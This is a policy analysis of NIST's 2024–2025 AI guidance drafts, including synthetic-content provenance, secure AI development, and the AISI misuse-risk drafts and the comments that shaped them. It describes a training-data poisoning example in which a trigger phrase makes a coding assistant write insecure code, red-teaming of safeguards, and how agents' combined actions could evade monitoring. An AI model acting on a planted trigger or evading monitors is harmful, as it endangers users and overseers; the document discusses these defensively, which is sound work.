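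*WPF advises NIST regarding synthetic content and data governance* says the World Privacy Forum asked NIST to consider human rights and the "digital exhaust" in metadata. NIST added a warning that leaked metadata could, in extreme cases, enable human rights abuses. It also added that if a file's metadata points to a web address, someone could track the people who visit it to check the file's history. These additions fit the group's requests, but CDT had also stressed human rights, so the World Privacy Forum may not have been the only influence.

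### Standards and terminology

The draft mentioned C2PA in its discussion of metadata and did not criticise it. In the final version, NIST described the specification in much more detail and noted that the main evaluation of its possible harms was C2PA's own. NIST called for more outside testing and noted that some experts were concerned about the specification's security and complexity.

NIST links to material on those concerns from Infosys, a technology company that commented on the draft, and from the project behind SEAL, a rival way of signing files. Infosys may have prompted the criticism, but the link alone is weak evidence of this. C2PA also commented on the draft and had less reason to ask for such a passage.

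In *PAI Comments to NIST Report on Reducing the Risks* (2024), the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, asked NIST to use the terms "direct" and "indirect" disclosure consistently. NIST's changes match this request fairly well. It moved both terms to a new section on labels, where direct disclosures are labels that people can see or hear, and indirect disclosures are machine-readable records that a platform may or may not show to users.

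A company could watermark every image its AI makes and still leave viewers unaware that the images are AI-generated. Labels can also lead viewers to think that all synthetic content is deceptive. NIST cites an academic analysis that separates labels about how content was made, such as "AI-generated", from labels about its possible harm, such as "manipulated".

Verance, a watermarking company, complained that NIST had cited two parts of a broadcasting standard but missed a third, which lets a device use watermarks to retrieve information from online servers. In the main text of the final version, NIST replaced the references to specific parts with a more general mention of the standards.

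### Abusive images

NIST discussed child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images of adults in the same section. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) wanted NIST to treat them separately because sexual images of adults are often legal, and nobody can tell from an image alone whether the person in it consented. CDT feared that filters for non-consensual images would also remove educational, medical, artistic and consensual material.

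NIST kept the two subjects together but added a caveat at the start of the section that safeguards may not work equally well for both, and that many nude images of adults are consensual or do not show real people. It also kept the suggestion that developers could train filters on sexually explicit content in general and use them to clean training data. The caveat partly addresses CDT's concern, but the filtering advice largely does not.

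Filtering also has limits in protecting children. NIST explains that a model may combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children with what it learned from sexual images of adults. A developer could therefore remove every known abuse image from the training data, and the model could still produce new ones.

After an abusive image has spread, platforms can use hashes to recognise copies without sharing the image. Some hashes change completely if someone alters a single pixel, while others stay similar after small edits but sometimes match unrelated images. CDT complained that NIST had not analysed existing databases of hashes, such as Take It Down and StopNCII. NIST mentions StopNCII.org in the final version. NIST also suggests there that AI tools could show warnings to people who seem to be looking for child abuse material, which is close to another of CDT's requests. Thorn and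 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation also commented on the draft and may have asked for similar things.

Watermarks are less useful here because a victim can be humiliated even if everyone knows the image is fake. NIST also warns that abusers could add a false AI watermark to a photograph of real abuse so that investigators are less likely to look for the child.

CDT suggested legal protection for companies that filter child abuse material, similar to the protection Microsoft wanted for testing. NIST cannot change the law, but it suggests an indirect way to test models. A developer could check separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content and realistic images of children, and whether it is good at combining other concepts. NIST acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how reliable this would be.

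CDT's broader requests had little effect. It wanted NIST to propose a continuing process for AI developers, social media companies, researchers and users to work together. It also pointed out that the draft called for more research at least eight times without saying who should give researchers the data. In the final version, NIST says coordination matters and lists many more research topics, but it proposes no such process and does not ask companies to share data with independent researchers.

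### Revisions without a clear request behind them

NIST became more pessimistic about watermarks between April and November. It said in the draft that people had tampered with many watermarks, but that the more robust kinds were comparatively difficult to attack. It said in the final version that researchers have "consistently" found most current methods vulnerable to removal. Some of the research it cites appeared after the draft, so either that research or the public comments may explain the change. NIST also added a warning that most of the methods in the report may be years away from widespread use on mobile devices.

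Other changes narrowed the report. NIST removed copyright problems from the draft's list of harms of synthetic content, and "asserting ownership" from its list of uses of these techniques. Three music industry associations had filed a joint comment on the draft, but they had little reason to want this change. NIST also removed a passage about harm to people who face discrimination on several grounds at once, although the Future of Privacy Forum had stressed the risks to marginalised communities.

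The final report is still a voluntary reference in 2026, but the revocation of Biden's order ended the requirement for follow-up guidance.

### Secure development of AI models

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework is a general guide to building software with fewer security flaws. It covers how to prepare an organisation, protect its software, write secure code and respond to vulnerabilities. In NIST SP 800-218A, titled *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), Booth, Souppaya and colleagues supplement the framework with practices and recommendations for AI, so companies need to use the two together.

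AI models need extra guidance because much of their behaviour comes from training data. For example, if a company trains a coding assistant on public code, an attacker could publish many examples in which a particular phrase comes just before insecure code. If the company includes them in its training data, the assistant might write insecure code whenever that phrase appears. Reviewing the company's own software would not reveal the problem. Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks* identifies malicious training data as a main concern of the draft.

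Practice PW.3 in the supplement addresses this kind of attack. The company would check its data for signs of tampering before training, and remove or correct anything suspicious. It would also record where the data came from, noting any with no known source. These steps make an attack harder and could help the company trace the cause later. They cannot rule out an attack, because malicious examples can look normal and a company that collects billions of web pages will not know who wrote most of them.

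Another task, PS.1.3, covers protecting model weights, and most of the safety groups' proposals depend on that protection. The forum post *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents* suggested that developers should also document why they chose a model and its hyperparameters (settings that control training). Such a record could help people review these decisions, but it would not make the weights harder to steal.

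NIST intends the supplement for companies that produce AI models or build systems with them, and for organisations that acquire those systems. It covers many more companies than the few that train the most powerful models. A business that buys an AI product can use the supplement to decide what to ask its supplier, even if it could not carry out the training practices itself.

The forum post also asked whether NIST tends to take good comments into account. There is little sign that comments changed the supplement's basic approach. When NIST released the final version on 26 July 2024, it described its purpose in the same words it had used for the draft. The supplement stayed in place as voluntary guidance after Trump revoked the order.

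### The plan for international standards

The last of the four drafts, NIST AI 100-5, set out how the United States would work with other countries on AI standards. NIST lists comments from BSA, which had already warned against country-specific standards, and from Business Roundtable, the wireless industry association CTIA and the campaign group Control AI, among others. NIST describes the July 2024 version of the plan as a revision "based on the 57 comments received", but this description does not link any change to a particular request. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025), the edition NIST issued in April 2025, made only minor editorial updates. NIST chose to keep the plan in print after Trump revoked the order that required it, and the April 2025 edition appears to be the current one.

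## The first misuse-risk draft and the objections to it

The same week it finished the generative AI profile, NIST released a narrower and more demanding draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), or NIST AI 800-1. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) wrote it mainly for the companies that first develop these models. It covers only deliberate misuse, such as using a model to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. AISI left bias, hallucinations and accidents to other guidance.

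The guidance was voluntary. AISI set seven objectives and suggested 21 practices for meeting them. A developer could use other practices if it explained why they worked at least as well.

According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on this first draft. Safety groups mostly welcomed it. In its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the advocacy group Center for AI Policy praised the risk thresholds, the whistleblower protections and the legal safe harbours for outside researchers. Trade associations and supporters of open-weight models had more objections.

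### One threat profile, from forecast to disclosure

A threat profile describes who might misuse a model, what they would try to do, and which of the model's abilities would help them. Suppose a developer worries that a criminal gang could use its next model to break into hospital computer systems and demand a ransom. Under AISI's seven objectives, it would deal with that threat as follows:

1. Anticipate the misuse. Before training the model, the developer forecasts its hacking ability by comparing it with similar existing models. It estimates how often gangs might attempt such attacks, and how much the model would help them compared with the tools they already have.
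2. Make a plan. The developer sets a risk threshold for this profile, which is the level of risk it considers unacceptable, after weighing the model's potential benefits. It also plans when its security and safeguards need to be ready.
3. Manage the risk of theft. The developer combines the forecast with the chance that someone will steal the model. If the result is above its threshold, it should "adjust or halt further development" until it has reduced the risk.
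4. Measure the risk. The developer can start with cheap tests, but needs more precise ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Before concluding that the gang probably could not misuse the model, it checks that a well-resourced red team has tried and failed. AISI wanted these teams to consist of outside experts who are "meaningfully independent" of the developer.
5. Decide whether to deploy. The developer considers how much access the gang would get, adds safeguards and gathers evidence that they work. It goes ahead only if the risk is adequately managed and within its own tolerance. Otherwise it changes, delays or cancels the release.
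6. Watch for misuse. After release, the developer monitors the model where possible and follows a plan for responding to attacks. It also protects employees who report problems and pays outsiders who find flaws.
7. Disclose. The developer publishes regular reports on its tests and safeguards, and sends verified cases of misuse to incident databases.

The theft provision was especially demanding, because a developer might have to stop work on a model that nobody had yet released or misused. AISI gave no formula for combining a model's abilities with the chance of theft. The simplest would be to multiply the chance of theft by the harm a thief could do. A developer that expected its next model to be twice as harmful if stolen would then have to halve the chance of theft to keep the risk the same.

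AISI let each company choose its own thresholds, so a company with a high tolerance for risk could still release a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute had warned of the same problem with NIST's original framework.

### Setting a threshold when measurement is weak

AISI itself listed seven reasons why misuse risk is hard to measure. For example, a model's performance on one task may be poor evidence of its performance on a similar one. Attackers may need equipment or materials that no model can provide, so a model's dangerous abilities do not always lead to much harm. Methods for testing safeguards were new, and testers cannot safely or ethically do everything a criminal might.

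SIIA (2024) welcomed this list but thought AISI's practices did not take enough account of it. SIIA wanted technical guidance for each practice, and an "aspirational" label on any practice that lacked it. Lawmakers had begun to write NIST guidance into law, SIIA said, citing Colorado's AI law, and it worried that a company might be legally required to do something that nobody yet knew how to do.

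AISI had already described its objectives as aspirational and said that some practices would not suit every situation. Labelling individual practices would still have been useful, because some methods were much more mature than others. Companies knew how to hire outside red teams, for instance, but nobody could reliably estimate how often gangs would use AI to attack hospitals.

The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, wanted AISI to recommend more research. It objected to the assumption that developers could use safety protocols "that do not yet exist". But some did exist, including the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developers also needed some guidance for the models they would keep releasing while researchers worked on better methods.

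Five GovAI researchers, including Schuett and Williams, gave a more practical answer in a comment that shares the draft's title, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They distinguished risk thresholds, which concern the probability and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate.

In the hospital example, a risk threshold might be a 1% chance per year that the model helps a gang shut down a hospital. To check whether the model exceeds it, the developer would have to estimate how many gangs would try, how skilled they would be and how well hospitals could defend themselves. A capability threshold might be that people with little hacking experience succeed in a simulated break-in twice as often with the model as without it. The developer can run that experiment. If the model crosses the threshold,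 the developer must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it.

Schuett and colleagues thought risk estimates were still too unreliable to determine whether a company should deploy a model. They wanted developers to use risk thresholds mainly for choosing capability thresholds. This was a smaller role than Schuett and two co-authors had proposed in February, when they suggested comparing risk estimates with preset limits for the biggest decisions.

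Capability thresholds do not remove the uncertainty, because setting the limit at twice as many successful break-ins rather than three times as many still depends on a rough judgement about harm. Test results can also be misleading. Schuett and colleagues noted that a model might do well on questions about weapons of mass destruction because it had memorised the answers. They recommended checking such results in other ways, including experiments on how much a model helps real people.

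They also wanted developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in nuclear energy and aviation already prepare safety cases. Developers of less capable models could follow a lighter version of the guidance. The researchers estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models that matched the order's definition in size and training method, but thought few, if any, posed serious risks. Without a clearer definition, some developers might take expensive precautions for little benefit.

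Companies should set a risk threshold even when measurement is weak, and they should leave the margin for error that AISI recommended, especially for severe or uncertain risks. A company that releases a model has in effect decided that the risk is acceptable, and outsiders can challenge that decision more easily if the company has written down its limit.

### Marginal risk and benefits

Four days after NIST released the draft, NTIA published its report on open-weight models. NTIA recommended assessing the risks and benefits that these models add compared with closed models and other technologies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), SIIA and the AI Alliance all wanted NIST to take the same approach, partly so that two Commerce agencies would not give conflicting advice.

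AISI had already done some of this by asking developers to compare a model's help with what an attacker could get elsewhere, as the Frontier Model Forum (2024) pointed out. The forum asked AISI to state explicitly whether it meant marginal risk. The forum thought the comparison suited weapons risks but not always social harms. For bias, it said, knowing whether a system is biased at all is more important than knowing whether it is more biased than the alternatives.

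AISI told developers to weigh benefits when setting their risk thresholds, which then apply to deployment decisions. Jung (2024), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, written for a technology policy think tank, was therefore wrong to claim that NIST mentioned weighing benefits only in a footnote on the last page. But AISI did not explain how to weigh benefits, and it discussed the risks of releasing model weights at much greater length than the benefits.

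Marginal risk also depends on what a developer compares the model with. If each new model helps hackers only slightly more than the last, companies could approve every release while the total danger grew considerably. Comparing each model with the tools available before AI would avoid this problem. But it would also count help that attackers could already get from other models, so withholding the new model might achieve little.

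### Whether the guidance could apply to open-weight models

Jung called the draft "inherently hostile" to open-sourcing models. A research fellow complained in a comment for the Mercatus Center (2024) that AISI had treated open-source AI as an "inconvenient afterthought". ICLE, a law and economics research centre, also worried about the draft's effect on open-source development. The main problem was AISI's advice to monitor models and withdraw them if necessary, which developers cannot do with downloaded copies.

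Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, argued that AISI had written the draft for large companies that control their models centrally. Many people may handle an open-weight model, and its developers may be a small group that lacks the resources for the same procedures. Mozilla proposed describing "gradients of access", from a chat window to downloadable weights, and listing the risks at each level. It also asked how to count systems that combine several models, such as whether four models with four billion parameters each, running together, would count as a dual-use foundation model.

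Some objections were weaker. The AI Alliance wanted AISI to clarify that developers need to keep only proprietary models' weights confidential, but AISI had already limited its advice on theft to cases where preventing theft was necessary to manage misuse. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights may also need good security until it has finished testing. Otherwise, a thief could take the model before the developer discovered it was too dangerous to release.

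AISI also made some allowance for open-weight models in its advice on monitoring, suggesting that developers look for other ways to detect patterns of misuse and plan how to use what they learn in future decisions. The AI Alliance proposed more practical measures, including red-teaming before release, safety tools for businesses that adapt a model, and ways for users to report harmful outputs. These would help people who want to use a model safely, but criminals attacking hospitals would have no reason to install the safety tools or report their own misuse.

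The guidance on testing before release can apply to open-weight models with little change. AISI wanted red teams to consider attackers with every level of access, including direct access to the weights. If a capable red team with the weights cannot carry out the hospital attack, the developer has a good argument for publishing them. If the team succeeds, the developer may have to keep the weights private, as Esvelt and colleagues had already suggested.

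SIIA thought the conditions for deployment would be extremely difficult for any developer to meet, and perhaps impossible for developers of open models. It expected people to interpret "managing" risk as eliminating it. AISI let each company set its own risk tolerance and take benefits into account, so it had not asked for zero risk. But a regulator or court might later apply a stricter standard, especially if lawmakers made the guidance binding.

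Jung wanted NIST to write separate documents for open and closed models. Schuett and colleagues also supported treating the two differently, but they would be stricter with the most powerful open-weight models. They wanted developers to consider other forms of release, assess the risks more thoroughly, and not publish the weights of any model more capable than all existing ones. Separate documents could clarify which practices apply to which models, but would not settle whether the benefits of openness can justify an irreversible release.

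### Duties beyond the first developer

AISI concentrated on a model's first developer because that company has the most influence over the model's abilities, its safeguards and how people get access to it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that this put "unrealistic responsibilities" on developers and left out other companies. BSA (2024), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, explained how a developer's view of misuse depends on the way it distributes a model:

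| How customers use the model | What the first developer can see |
|---|---|
| Through the developer's API | Some of the model's activity, but not always the purpose |
| Through another company's online software | Less activity, and usually not who that company's customers are |
| On their own machines, under a commercial agreement | Nothing about its use after delivery |
| By downloading an open-weight model | Nothing about its use, or who is using it |

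Monitoring can be difficult for closed models too. BSA said that companies selling online software often cannot pass on information about misuse, because their contracts and privacy policies prevent them from looking at their customers' data. It concluded that deployers might be better placed to monitor AI systems.

That is often true when a business wants to prevent misuse by its own staff or customers, but not when the deployer is the attacker, such as a gang running a model on its own machines. Only the first developer can decide whether to train a model, test it before anyone else has access, and withhold the weights. AISI therefore had good reason to focus on first developers for decisions before release, but less reason for monitoring afterwards.

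The AI Alliance suggested that AISI either cover every company in the supply chain or limit the guidance to risks that first developers are uniquely able to reduce. It pointed out that summarising a restaurant's lunch options is much less risky than summarising threats from a terrorist organisation, although the technical task is the same. Schuett and colleagues preferred to keep the focus on first developers. They also wanted those developers to consider limiting how other companies could modify their models, and to set up ways to exchange information about misuse with those companies. AISI later expanded its guidance for other companies, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025).

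In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked AISI to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots. Developers could then test for the predictable risks first, and deployers could look for problems that arise only in a particular setting.

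The Center for Data Innovation also wanted guidance on systems with several AI agents, where misuse could spread from one agent to another. Schuett and colleagues explained that ordinary monitoring might miss this because each agent's output could look harmless even if the agents' combined actions were harmful. They suggested monitoring what agents do to their surroundings and having agents identify themselves to the people and services they deal with.

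The center also asked for a way to report misuse after deployment. AISI had already recommended that developers report misuse to incident databases, but left them to define which events to report. BSA wanted more clarity about what counts as an AI incident, who would know about one and where to report it. Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to consider reporting near misses too, since companies can learn from an attack that almost worked.

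### Outside testers and public reports

BSA again defended in-house red teams, adding that giving outsiders open-ended access to a model could create security weaknesses and expose proprietary technology. It also argued that red-teaming is expensive, especially for small developers, and that companies could not easily compare results because there were no standard techniques. BSA accepted that outside experts could be useful for risks like biological weapons, but thought internal teams could assess many other risks.

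The concerns about security and cost are reasonable, but the lack of standard techniques is a problem for internal teams too. If anything, that lack strengthens the case for independent testers, because a company can more easily choose a favourable test when there is no accepted method.

The Frontier Model Forum, which also represents AI companies, was more positive about outside expertise. It considered expert advice essential for writing threat profiles and asked AISI to specify what kinds of experts it meant. For biological risks, it recommended people with laboratory experience, such as microbiologists and virologists.

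The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that AISI had not given specific instructions for red-teaming, although Biden's order required guidelines on it. The criticism was partly fair. AISI explained how to choose a red team, what access to give it and how to interpret its results, but not how to carry out particular tests.

Industry groups also objected to publishing some of the information that AISI wanted developers to disclose. BSA considered test results and training data sources commercially sensitive. SIIA feared that public reports could give attackers a "roadmap" and expose companies to lawsuits. The Frontier Model Forum warned that published test questions might end up in training data, which would make later results unreliable. It suggested publishing some questions and keeping the rest secret.

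AISI had anticipated several of these problems. It asked developers to document only a representative sample of their test data, and to leave out of public reports any details that would endanger the public or make safeguards ineffective. It made no similar exception for trade secrets, so BSA's objection was stronger than the security objections.

Schuett and colleagues suggested that companies tell the government some things they should not make public. For example, if a new model could make criminals much better at hacking, officials might need to strengthen cyber defences before its release. A confidential warning could give hospitals time to prepare without revealing to gangs what the model could do.

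### Scope and order of the guidance

In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), MIRI supported the work on misuse but wanted later guidance on accidents and misalignment. The Center for AI Policy considered misalignment as important as misuse. AISI's tests would not necessarily detect misalignment, because a red team can show that criminals cannot bypass a model's safeguards without showing how the model will behave when nobody is trying to misuse it.

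Schuett and colleagues also wanted AISI to point out that parts of the guidance could apply to biological design tools that fall outside the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

Other comments addressed the order of the practices. IAPS recommended arranging the objectives by stage, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The Center for AI Policy wanted a roadmap showing when to carry out each practice. In the draft, AISI listed measurement fourth, after planning and theft protection, but it also advised developers to test a model repeatedly during training if their forecasts were uncertain. A developer that followed the objectives in numbered order might start those tests too late.

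## What the second misuse-risk draft changed

NIST released the second draft of NIST AI 800-1 on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked Biden's order. At more than 60 pages, it was about three times as long as the first draft, mostly because of new appendices. NIST said the revision drew on comments from more than 70 experts, and listed five main changes. AISI added an appendix on measuring risk, and two more covering chemical and biological misuse in one and cyber misuse in the other. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, adapted the guidance for open-weight models, and added advice for companies other than a model's original developer.

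NIST's list leaves out another kind of change. AISI also softened several of the firmest recommendations in the first draft.

### The two drafts side by side

The U.S. AI Safety Institute kept all seven objectives but merged two practices on model theft, which reduced the number of practices from 21 to 20. The numbers below are from the second draft.

| Practice | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
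|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Forecast abilities | Came after the threat profiles | Comes first, and uses evidence of how people have misused similar models |
| 1.2 Write threat profiles | Name the attacker, the task and the relevant abilities | Also set out the chain of tasks that leads to harm |
| 1.3 Assess risk | Estimate the impact and how often attackers might try | Estimate likelihood and impact, and the model's marginal risk |
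| 2.1 Set the strategy | Name an unacceptable level of risk for each threat profile | Match worrying abilities with safeguards |
| 2.2 Make a plan | Set goals and dates for security and safeguards | Also plan how to decide on deployment |
| 3.1 Assess security risk | Covers "model theft" | Covers "unauthorized access" |
| 3.2 Secure the model | Two practices, one of which compares the risk from theft with the developer's threshold | One practice, with no threshold |
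| 4.1 Test abilities | Use cheap tests first where suitable | Similar, with tests during training, after it and inside products |
| 4.2 Red-team safeguards | Rely on independent outside experts | Treat independence as one factor in choosing a team |
| 5.1 Add safeguards | Get "reliable evidence" that they work | Get "evidence" that they work |
| 5.2 Assess each deployment | Consider how it would affect misuse risk | Consider the risk that remains after safeguards |
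| 5.3 Decide on deployment | Modify, delay or cancel it if the risk is too high | Modify or delay it |
| 6.1 Monitor | Watch for misuse where possible | Also work with cloud companies, platforms and police |
| 6.2 Respond | Plan for misuse, for example by restricting access | Similar, but the example is now new or stronger safeguards |
| 6.3 Take reports | Hear concerns from employees and contractors | Also hear concerns from the public |
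| 6.4 Protect researchers | Promise not to sue those who act in good faith | Same |
| 6.5 Offer bounties | Pay people who find flaws | Same |
| 7.1 Publish reports | Describe tests before deployment, and safeguards | Also describe tests after deployment |
| 7.2 Share practices | Inform independent people who can expose failings | Inform other companies and organisations in the supply chain |
| 7.3 Report misuse | Send verified cases to incident databases | Also send them to other developers |

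### From risk thresholds to safeguards

The most important change is to practice 2.1. In the first draft, AISI told developers to set a risk threshold for each threat profile. Under the second draft, a developer worried about a gang attacking hospitals would list the abilities that could help the gang, choose safeguards for those abilities, and explain why it thinks the safeguards are adequate.

This is closer to what Schuett and colleagues had recommended because it links safeguards to what a model can do. But AISI did not ask for the capability thresholds they wanted. If tests show that the model doubles the number of break-ins novices complete, the developer can still decide afterwards that this is acceptable.

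AISI still refers to an organisation's "risk tolerances", and says that a developer documenting a decision to deploy should explain why the risk fell within them. The developer can hardly do so without having decided how much risk it would tolerate, but AISI no longer tells it to decide this in advance.

Without a threshold, AISI's advice on leaving a margin of safety is also less useful. In the first draft, the margin was between the estimated risk and the most risk the organisation would tolerate. If that threshold was a 1% chance of a hospital shutdown per year, and the developer wanted a margin of half a percentage point, it would release the model only if it estimated the chance at 0.5% or less. In the second draft, the margin is between the estimated risk and the risk the developer expects in the real world. That helps the developer correct an optimistic estimate, but it has no threshold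 to compare the corrected estimate with when deciding whether to release the model.

AISI also loosened the conditions for deployment. It replaced "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed" with "Adopt appropriate deployment strategies based on misuse risk assessments", and dropped "canceled" from the options for a model whose risk is too high. This last change may make little practical difference, since a company can delay a release indefinitely, but the new wording makes it easier to treat eventual release as the normal outcome.

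SIIA had asked AISI to label practices "aspirational" when no technical guidance existed for them. AISI instead removed that word from its definition of an objective, which became a "target outcome". But it added in a footnote that the science may be too weak for developers to fully achieve some objectives, in which case the practices may mainly help them make progress. This partly met SIIA's request, although AISI did not identify which practices the footnote covers.

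### Security and the advice to halt development

AISI defined "unauthorized access" almost the same way it had defined "model theft". Both terms cover stealing a model's weights and breaking into a system to use the model. The new term excludes misuse by people with legitimate access, such as tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards.

AISI also added "(if necessary)" to the title of the objective, which made it clearer that a developer planning to publish its weights does not always have to keep them secret. The first draft already contained this condition in the text under the title, so the substance did not change.

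AISI kept the advice to "adjust or halt further development" but changed when it applies. In the first draft, it depended on the developer's calculation of the risk from theft. In the second, AISI says a developer should build a model that depends on secrecy only if it has sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access, and should adjust or halt the work if it learns that this risk has increased. The developer no longer has to calculate the risk from theft, so outsiders would find it harder to show that a company should have stopped.

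AISI made a similar change in its appendix of possible safeguards. Under the heading on stopping development, the most drastic option changed from "not develop the model at all" in the first draft to delaying development in the second.

### Less independent scrutiny

BSA had defended in-house red teams, and AISI moved towards its position. In the second draft, AISI tells developers to choose a red team for its ability to succeed at the task, and to consider its expertise, independence, range of perspectives and incentives. A company could follow this advice with a team of its own employees.

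Testers need skill, because an independent team that knows little about hacking could give false reassurance. But AISI had already asked for skilled teams in the first draft, so the revision removed a safeguard against biased testing without doing much to improve the quality of the testers.

The change to practice 7.2 has received less attention but may matter as much. In the first draft, AISI wanted developers to share details of their risk management with people who were independent of the model's development and could disclose failings publicly. In the second, it wanted developers to share these details with other developers, deployers and organisations in the supply chain, "as appropriate". These recipients may learn useful methods, but a customer or business partner has less reason than an independent outsider to expose a company's mistakes.

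AISI did keep the safe harbours for outside researchers, the bounties for finding flaws, and its advice that developers consider giving vetted researchers versions of a model with fewer safeguards. Outsiders would therefore still have ways to find problems after release, even if a company used only its own staff to look for them beforehand.

Incident reporting, which the Center for Data Innovation had requested, was already in the first draft.

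### Marginal risk and other companies

AISI now states in the scope section that the guidance applies to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". Several organisations had asked for this approach, and some of them had hoped AISI would cite NTIA's report on open-weight models, which it does here. The comments very likely influenced this change, although no single organisation can take credit for it.

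AISI tells developers to compare a new model with the tools attackers already have, including existing AI models. This comparison does not address small increases in risk that add up over successive models. If each of five successive models raised the success rate of attacks on hospitals by 10% over the one before, the total increase would be about 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). AISI advises developers to update their estimates as conditions change, but it does not ask anyone to track the total.

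A new section describes what eight other groups can do:

- Cloud companies and other compute providers can protect model weights.
- Platforms that host models can set terms of service and look for misuse.
- Businesses that adapt or deploy models can add safeguards suited to their use.
- App stores and other distribution platforms can monitor applications and report misuse.
- Outside evaluators and auditors can help set standards for reliable tests.
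- Academic researchers can develop better safeguards and ways to measure risk.
- Government agencies can study sensitive threats in classified settings and enforce the law.
- Users and the public can report misuse and flaws.

The new advice in the second draft responds to complaints that AISI had put too much responsibility on a model's original developer. But most of the advice is brief, and AISI did not resolve BSA's concern that software companies often cannot look at their customers' data.

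For open-weight models, AISI suggested offering a model through an API before publishing its weights, setting up a way to hear about misuse, and working with hosting platforms to deal with modified versions that people distribute for harmful purposes. These steps are practical for a small developer, but a trial through an API does not show how people will misuse the model once they can remove its safeguards.

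### The new appendices

The appendices go some way towards meeting requests from SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for more technical detail.

The appendix on measurement distinguishes five kinds of test by how closely they resemble the actual misuse:

| Kind of test | Example | What a result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system | How well the model performs the dangerous task |
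| Safe proxy | Helping someone make a harmless agent that resembles a dangerous one | Nearly the same, with less danger |
| One part of the task | Helping a novice with a difficult laboratory step | Failure suggests that the model would do badly at the whole task |
| Similar skills | Helping with ordinary laboratory work | Rough evidence, which is better if the skills are very similar |
| Easier task | Finding security flaws in short pieces of code | Failure suggests low risk, but success reveals little |

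Easier tests become less useful as models improve. AISI noted in its appendix on chemical and biological misuse that leading models often matched human experts on these tests.

That appendix recommends several kinds of test. AISI generally considered "uplift studies" more reliable than having experts judge a model's answers. These studies compare people who have a model's help with people who do not. AISI advised using enough participants to rule out a worrying effect and matching their skills to those of likely attackers. It also advised looking closely at the most successful participants, because a model that barely improves the average result might still make a few people dangerous.

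One example in the appendix is misleading. AISI imagines that laboratory studies found that model A gives people "sufficient uplift" to make a virus, and that model B does much worse than A on questions about laboratory work. It suggests that B's developer might therefore consider the risk manageable. But B could be less helpful than A and still help too much. The comparison would be reassuring only if the studies had found that A did not provide dangerous help.

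The cyber appendix contains the draft's most explicit calculation. AISI suggests starting with the harm that a type of attack already causes, then estimating how a model could increase it in three ways:

1. Automation lets each attacker make more attempts.
2. Attainment makes each attempt more likely to succeed.
3. Accessibility lets more people make attempts.

Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20% of the time a gang spends on each attack. An attack that used to take ten hours now takes eight, so the gang can carry out five attacks in the time it used to need for four, an increase of 25%. If harm rises in proportion, it reaches 1.25 times the baseline, and the model's marginal risk is 0.25 times the baseline.

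The three effects can also compound. If a model increased the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the success rate by 25% each, successful attacks would almost double (1.25³ ≈ 1.95). AISI acknowledged that real effects would rarely be so simple. The extra targets might be harder to break into, which would reduce the increase, or cheaper attacks might attract more criminals, which would enlarge it. For rare disasters, it suggested multiplying the harm by the increase in likelihood.

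AISI also pointed out that the accuracy an attacker needs depends on the task. A gang that can try again without getting caught may benefit from an unreliable model. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 64%. A gang that gets only one attempt against a closely monitored hospital network would need a much more reliable model. A developer should therefore decide what kind of attack it is worried about before interpreting a test score.

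### Who influenced the revision

Several organisations thought the new draft reflected their advice. The AI Alliance wrote that NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations", but did not list them. The claim is plausible, since AISI's changes on marginal risk, the supply chain and open-weight models all fit the group's comments. But other commenters had made similar requests, so AISI might have made the same changes without the AI Alliance's comments.

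The Center for AI Policy said more cautiously that several changes were "aligned with" its earlier feedback, and gave the greater detail on timing as an example. AISI had added a diagram matching the objectives to stages in a model's life, and explained that planning, security and disclosure may apply at every stage. The center had asked for a roadmap of this kind. IAPS had also wanted AISI to organise the objectives by stage, but AISI kept them in their original order.

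The center had less success with the risk thresholds, which it had praised in the first draft. Industry groups had more reason to welcome the new wording on thresholds, red teams and deployment. It is unclear whether their comments led to these changes, because AISI did not explain its reasons, and Schuett and colleagues had also warned against relying too heavily on risk estimates.

### What commenters still wanted in March 2025

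The Federal Register notice invited comments until 15 March 2025, nearly eight weeks after Biden's order was revoked. Several organisations still submitted detailed suggestions.

The Center for AI Policy again wanted companies to decide what level of risk was unacceptable before they measured it. A company that sets its limit afterwards can choose one that its model happens to meet. The center also asked AISI to:

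- clarify which documents companies should share beyond their public reports;
- encourage companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith;
- include security incidents in reporting, as well as confirmed misuse; and
- add examples of ways to release a model with different levels of access.

Reporting security incidents could be especially useful, because learning that a model had been stolen might give other developers and the government time to prepare before anyone misused it. The center also repeated its request for separate guidance on misalignment and loss of control.

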